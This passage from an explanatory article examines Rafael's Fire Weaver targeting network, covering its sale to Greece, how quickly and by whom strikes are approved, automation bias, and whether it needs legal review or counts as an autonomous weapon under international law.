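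Olanski said in 2018 that sales to several countries were in process, but the publicly known activity that followed was mostly marketing. In November 2020 EDR Magazine reported that Rafael was proposing a combat vehicle package for South Korea's Tiger 4.0 army modernisation programme, and filed the story under Fire Weaver and several other Rafael products. The spokesperson who talked to Savage said Dutch forces showed "considerable interest" at a London arms fair in 2021. They had also attended the German study's event. Rafael planned to demonstrate the system in 2022 to the Dutch special forces and marines, and to an Asian country it did not name. None of these contacts is known to have led to an order.

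Greece is the exception. On 29 March 2023 a Greek government council approved the purchase of Spike NLOS, a missile that can hit targets beyond the launcher's line of sight. Petrou reported in *Greece approves purchase of Spike NLOS* that the army's share was 17 systems and 340 missiles for €270 million. Greece and Israel then signed an agreement worth about €370 million, which also covered missiles for ships and aircraft.

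The Israel Ministry of Defense's announcement, *370 million Euro GTG Defense Exports Agreement* (2023), mentions only Spike missiles. Fire Weaver's name appeared a week later, when Aeronautics announced that it would supply dozens of Orbiter 3 drones under the same agreement. According to the company's statement, published by Aviation Defence Universe as *Aeronautics will supply the Greek Ministry of Defense* (2023), the drones find and identify targets, the missiles strike them, and Fire Weaver connects the drones to the missiles.

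Valpolini (2023), in *DEFEA 2023*, gives the fullest account, based on information from Rafael at an Athens arms fair. Greece was the first customer for a package that Rafael calls the NLOS Mission Task Force, with Fire Weaver as its "brain". Each platoon has two launcher vehicles and a third vehicle with a kit of two drones. A drone locates a target, and Fire Weaver assigns the target to the most suitable launcher. The contract covers 34 launchers and 17 drone kits, enough for 17 platoons, which matches the 17 systems the Greek council approved. Each launcher carries ten missiles, so the 340 missiles the council approved would fill every launcher once.

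This is good evidence that Fire Weaver was sold abroad, but as part of a missile package. Nobody has published a separate price for it, and Greece may have wanted the missiles and accepted the network that came with them. Valpolini also understood that the Greek version would not use some of the missile's features at first, including firing in volleys and handing a target over from one launch platform to another.

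Before any deliveries, Rafael's programme manager for Greece told Valpolini that the loop takes around 30 minutes with non-integrated systems and forecast that it would fall to two or three minutes. Three minutes is roughly the delay that Olanski had said made the IDF "irrelevant" in 2014. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because the Greek missiles reach 32 kilometres from a ground launcher, and a landing craft crossing a strait stays in view for longer than a gunman at a window. But the Greek figure does mean that "seconds instead of minutes" isn't a general property of Fire Weaver.

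Those deliveries were due to start in late 2024, about 18 months after signature, and to continue for three years. Prus (2025), in *Rafael brings defence technologies to Athens, eyes new deals in Greek market*, reported that Rafael was back in Athens in May 2025 looking for further contracts. No Greek loop times appear to have been published, and no other foreign order for Fire Weaver is publicly known as of late 2026.

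## Who decides to fire, and how fast

According to Cranny-Evans's report for Janes, a Rafael representative told a London conference in January 2020 that a battalion command post has to approve a Fire Weaver engagement. The operators of the sensor and the weapon must also both agree before the weapon fires, which Rafael calls *dual custody*. The representative said the sequence takes five seconds because nobody has to give voice commands over the radio.

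In the command post, an "attack officer" uses an application called the Fire Management Terminal to set safety zones, time limits and the level of autonomous activity, according to Defense Update. The officer can approve, decline or re-program the system's proposal at any time. Rafael said in its purchase announcement, published by EDR Magazine, that the commander keeps full control even when several sensor-to-shooter loops run in parallel.

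Rafael has not said when the five seconds begin, or whether they include the command post's approval. If they cover all three decisions in turn, and the network takes no time, each person has an average of 1.7 seconds, which is enough to press a button but hardly enough to study a window. The five-second figure makes more sense if the sensor operator has already been watching the window for several minutes and the gunner has it in the sight. Rafael's two demonstration results were much longer, at 17 and 40 seconds.

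The value of the second operator's consent depends on what that operator can see. A tank gunner looking at the marked window may notice that the man behind it is holding a camera tripod. A mortar crew three streets away cannot see the window, so its consent means only that the mortar is ready and the crew trusts the mark.

### What Rafael has said about autonomy

Writers on military AI distinguish between a human *in* the loop, who must approve each engagement before a weapon fires, and a human *on* the loop, who supervises and can step in but does not have to approve each one. Rafael has described Fire Weaver both ways.

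Israel Defense wrote in its report on the June 2018 launch that the system would manage and execute "autonomous multiple target engagement". Olanski was more explicit in an interview with Israel Defense later that year, saying that a commander could take the system's proposal and pull the trigger, or could "allow the system to pull the trigger" under conditions set in advance. He described an argument about this inside the IDF. Older commanders wanted tighter control as the fighting became more complicated, while younger ones thought technology should make more decisions as the battlefield became more chaotic. Olanski said that Rafael had stayed out of the argument, but the system it built could work either way.

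By 2020 Rafael was putting more emphasis on the commander. Valpolini, drawing on information from Rafael, wrote that the terminal gives the commander "the final word before the attack is launched", though it also lets the commander set levels of autonomous activity. In the same interview, Olanski said that in Rafael's two-person armoured vehicle, software would drive, search for the enemy and choose the weapon, while the crew would keep the "ethical decisions", meaning whether to shoot at a particular target.

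In its February 2021 release on the Fort Benning trial, *AEWE ~ US Army Assesses Rafael Fire Weaver*, Rafael promised a "constant human on the loop presence for lethal tactical decisions". Two trade publications that year gave a stronger assurance, that a human would be "in" the loop. Lye wrote that the system keeps a human in the loop for any decision to fire, and Monch's *Operational Assessment of Rafael Sensor-to-Shooter Solution* (2021) has "human-in-the-loop" in a sentence otherwise close to Rafael's. They may have understood the company correctly, since people often use the two terms loosely. Dynamit Nobel Defence, a German arms maker that markets Fire Weaver, also advertises "man-in-the-loop security".

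These statements can all be true if the level of autonomy is a setting. Olanski described the widest range of settings in 2018, and the 2020 conference account describes a cautious setting. Rafael doesn't appear to have said that it removed the option of firing under preset conditions, and Defense Update still listed the level of autonomy among the officer's settings in 2020. The IDF has not published the level it chose or said who may change it during a battle.

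### The case for speed

Rafael argues for speed because an enemy may be visible for only a few seconds. Approval that arrives after he has gone protects nobody, and soldiers who expect it to come late may use whatever weapon they have. Olanski also told Valpolini that officers have too much to process, and that even company and battalion commanders now deal with far more information, from many more sensors and weapons, than they did 20 years ago. Software that works out which weapons can reach a particular window leaves them with one less task.

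Fire Weaver may also lead to a better choice of weapon. A patrol under fire might ask for artillery because that is what it knows to request, when a small missile fired from the next street would hit the same room and leave the rest of the building standing. Rafael told Valpolini that Fire Weaver prevents friendly-fire incidents and "dramatically reduces" civilian casualties. The first claim is plausible, at least where the system has the correct positions of friendly troops, but Rafael has published no casualty figures to support either one.

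Olanski also compared Fire Weaver with Iron Dome, in which he said a computer makes the decision to intercept. He argued that a computer makes better decisions than a human operator in the chaos of battle, and asked, "So, should we give it up because there is no one to blame?" The comparison works for calculations such as which launcher can respond soonest, but much less well for deciding whom to shoot. Iron Dome fires at rockets, so an unnecessary interception mostly wastes an expensive missile, whereas an unnecessary shot through a window can kill a family.

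Rafael's best evidence for the value of speed is the August 2018 exercise, in which an IDF battalion with 17 Fire Weaver end points had to retake a village from an opposing force. Three other battalions had played the same exercise with the standard command system. Olanski told Valpolini that the Fire Weaver battalion finished its missions in a third of the time and closed three times as many loops. The opposing commander had beaten the other three battalions by waiting for them to enter the village, but against this one he was left with almost no forces. The exercise was a better test than a staged demonstration because it had a comparison group and an enemy trying to win. But only one battalion used the system, and Olanski did not say how often it fired at the wrong people or whether the exercise included civilians.

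If both figures in those results cover the whole exercise, the battalion closed loops at nine times the usual rate. An officer who used to approve four engagements an hour would now have to approve 36, or one every 100 seconds, while also running the rest of the battle. The battalion would need more people at the terminal, or each target would get less attention, or the officer would be tempted to raise the level of autonomy.

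Firing faster doesn't have to leave less time for judgment. If marking a window saves two minutes of radio conversation, the army can use one of them for a second look from a drone and still fire sooner than before. Whether it does depends on training, orders and the time limits in the terminal.

### Liu's two objections

In the RSIS paper, Liu writes that an IDF statement implied humans are in the loop, but that Fire Weaver's design "suggests otherwise as it can engage targets autonomously". Olanski's 2018 interview supports Liu's claim about the design, but it doesn't show that the IDF has ever let Fire Weaver shoot without approval, and Liu gives no example of this.

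Liu's other objection is that Fire Weaver's design combines the "target" and "engage" steps of the targeting cycle, collapsing the "firewall" between them. People who do not operate the weapon are supposed to check the target against the law and estimate the harm to civilians. The weapon's crew takes no part in choosing the target and is supposed to fire only after those people have approved it.

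The approval process that Cranny-Evans reported preserves some of the separation in Liu's model. The officer in the command post neither marks the target nor operates the weapon, and can refuse the strike. But the officer apparently judges the target and the proposed weapon in one decision, and no public account describes a separate check that the target is lawful. Dual custody departs further from Liu's model because it gives the weapon's crew a say in whether to attack. This isn't necessarily worse if the crew can see the target and is free to refuse.

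Ground troops have also never had this firewall for much of their shooting. A tank commander who sees a man aiming a rocket launcher identifies him, decides to fire and gives the order, all inside one vehicle. Fire Weaver with full approval involves more people than that, but it removes minutes from a radio call for artillery in which a fire-support officer might have questioned the request. Liu's objection is therefore strongest for distant weapons fired at someone else's request, where Rafael set out to remove the delay.

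### Whether the person approving can really judge

An officer who can decline proposals may hardly ever do so. Mimran and Dahan describe *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and consider it hard to avoid in intense fighting, when commanders must decide quickly under constant pressure to act. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting, and framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented influences the answer. Fire Weaver's screen could produce a framing effect, because an officer who sees a target, a ready weapon and a time limit may feel that the question is whether to stop an attack, when it should be whether to begin one.

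Wood and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test soldiers, so their article can't show how strong these effects would be in a command post. More usefully, they argue that objections to one kind of military AI do not automatically apply to another. The danger with software that recommends targets is that people hand over a judgment they should make themselves, while the main concerns with autonomous weapons are reliability and predictability. Fire Weaver could move between the two categories when an officer changes a setting. The weak point is people's attention if they approve every shot, or the preset conditions and the data if the system fires under those conditions.

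The closest reported case of rushed review in the IDF involves Lavender. Mimran and Dahan relay an allegation by the Israeli magazine +972 that officers spent an average of 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed and checked only whether the person was male. Fire Weaver's claimed sequence takes a quarter of that time. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Lavender inferred a person's role from data, whereas a soldier using Fire Weaver may see the target shooting.

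In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia suggests that such hurried reviews result from automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue. Sylvia discusses air strikes and explicitly excludes fire support for ground troops, but careful review is unlikely to be easier in a battalion command post on its third night of fighting than in an air force headquarters.

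Adding approvers reduces mistakes only if they judge for themselves. Suppose each of three people would recognise half of all mistaken targets. If they judge independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three (½ × ½ × ½). If two of them trust the soldier who marked the target, half the mistakes get through, and the record still shows three approvals.

A person also needs to understand a proposal to question it. Olanski told Israel Defense that every level of command sees the system's decision loops in real time. But an officer can see that the software chose a mortar without learning why it didn't choose a missile. Mimran and Dahan warn that such opacity can hinder investigations of incidents and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. They report that the IDF says the Gospel gives intelligence researchers understandable information about the basis for each recommendation. The IDF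 does not seem to have said the same about Fire Weaver.

### The target room

Mimran replies to critics of the IDF's AI tools that a commander makes the final decision and that specialists check the target first. Mimran and Dahan describe a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers, operational advisers and senior intelligence officers examine a proposed target and sometimes reject it. They want this review, and a separate approval by another authority in the chain of command, to apply "always".

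This answer doesn't fit Fire Weaver, though it is reasonable for the Gospel and Lavender, which propose targets long before a strike. The people in a target room cannot review a gunman who appears at a window for eight seconds, and a battalion that waited for them would lose the advantage the army bought the system for. Even for air strikes, Sylvia doubts that a military lawyer rigorously examined every target, given the number of strikes early in the war. Mimran has also defended the IDF by arguing that it uses its AI systems only in the intelligence-gathering phase, but Fire Weaver, which appears in the same overview, is used when soldiers are about to fire.

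Lawyers could do more of their work beforehand by reviewing the keep-out zones, the permitted munitions and the conditions under which a battalion may fire without asking a higher headquarters. That would be useful, but it can't replace judgment about a particular attack. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and that balance can change when a family walks into the room next door. Sylvia thinks it unlikely that anyone will program this body of law into targeting models, partly because it requires complex and often abstract reasoning. For battalion fire, the observer, the weapon's operator and the officer at the terminal therefore make most of the legal judgments at the moment of shooting.

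### The duty to verify and the duty to review

Those three people already have a legal duty. Mimran and Dahan cite the customary rule that anyone planning an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. What is feasible depends partly on time, so the law expects less checking from a soldier under fire than from a planner with a week to spare. A fast network may raise the standard, though, because if a drone operator can show the window from another angle within three seconds, asking for that view becomes feasible. An army also can't easily blame lack of time for a poor check if the only reason to hurry was a time limit that its own officer had typed into the terminal.

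States have a different obligation before a weapon reaches the troops. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI (2017). This duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare".

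Mimran and Dahan think Fire Weaver should undergo legal review because they read "means of warfare" broadly, to include equipment and systems that facilitate military operations. Liu regards the Gospel and Lavender as difficult cases but Fire Weaver as "more straightforward", since it could count as part of a weapon system. Olanski supported that argument by calling it a weapon system himself. In British practice, data links, target acquisition equipment and software for processing target data all require legal review, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). Fire Weaver combines all three functions.

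The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* points out that reviewers of military AI may also have to consider the rules on conducting attacks, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters and taking precautions. A useful review of Fire Weaver would therefore have to cover each level of autonomy an officer can select, not only the one in which people approve every shot. It would probably have to be repeated when Rafael retrains a model or connects a new detector.

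Israel has not joined the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. Lawyers disagree on whether the obligation has become customary law, which would bind every state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) covers that question and what states must review.

Accounts also conflict on whether Israel voluntarily conducts legal reviews of new weapons. In a statement to UN talks on autonomous weapons, Israel (2016) called such reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare. It said military lawyers advise on a project from its earliest stages and review it as it develops. Liu likewise writes that Israel has carried out Article 36 reviews voluntarily. But Mimran wrote in early 2026 that the United States, "unlike Israel", has used review procedures without joining the protocol. Mimran has served as a legal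 adviser to the IDF in the reserves, so the remark is hard to dismiss. Israel's lawyers may advise on individual projects without following a formal Article 36 procedure, which could explain the conflicting accounts. Israel has not published a review of Fire Weaver, and Liu could not establish whether any of the IDF's AI decision-support systems had gone through one.

### Whether it is an autonomous weapon

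Liu argues that Fire Weaver could instead count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify and engage targets without human intervention, and that a future treaty might then outlaw its use. Sari (2026) quotes the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), similarly refers to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

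Under these definitions, the answer depends on who picks the target as well as who fires. The table applies the definitions to three ways an army might set up the network. The third is hypothetical, since Rafael has not said publicly that any customer combines automatic target recognition with automatic firing.

| Set-up | Who picks the target | Who approves the shot | Autonomous weapon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
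| Full approval | A soldier | The command post and both operators | No |
| Preset firing at marked targets | A soldier | Nobody, if the conditions are met | Probably not |
| Preset firing with automatic target recognition | Software | Nobody, if the conditions are met | Yes |

The definitions might not cover the middle case because a soldier would have marked the target, even though the software would choose the weapon and fire it without further approval. Both definitions also refer to what a system *can* do, so if Fire Weaver can run in the third way, it might count as an autonomous weapon even when an army always requires approval.

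No treaty is close to settling this. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (UN transcript, 2026). But *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, as quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted a new law. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures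 would be legally binding.

Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also names Israel among the opponents, but the other reports do not confirm this. Mills says states have until 2028 to work out a possible accord. Because the convention works by consensus, Israel alone could block a text that covered Fire Weaver.
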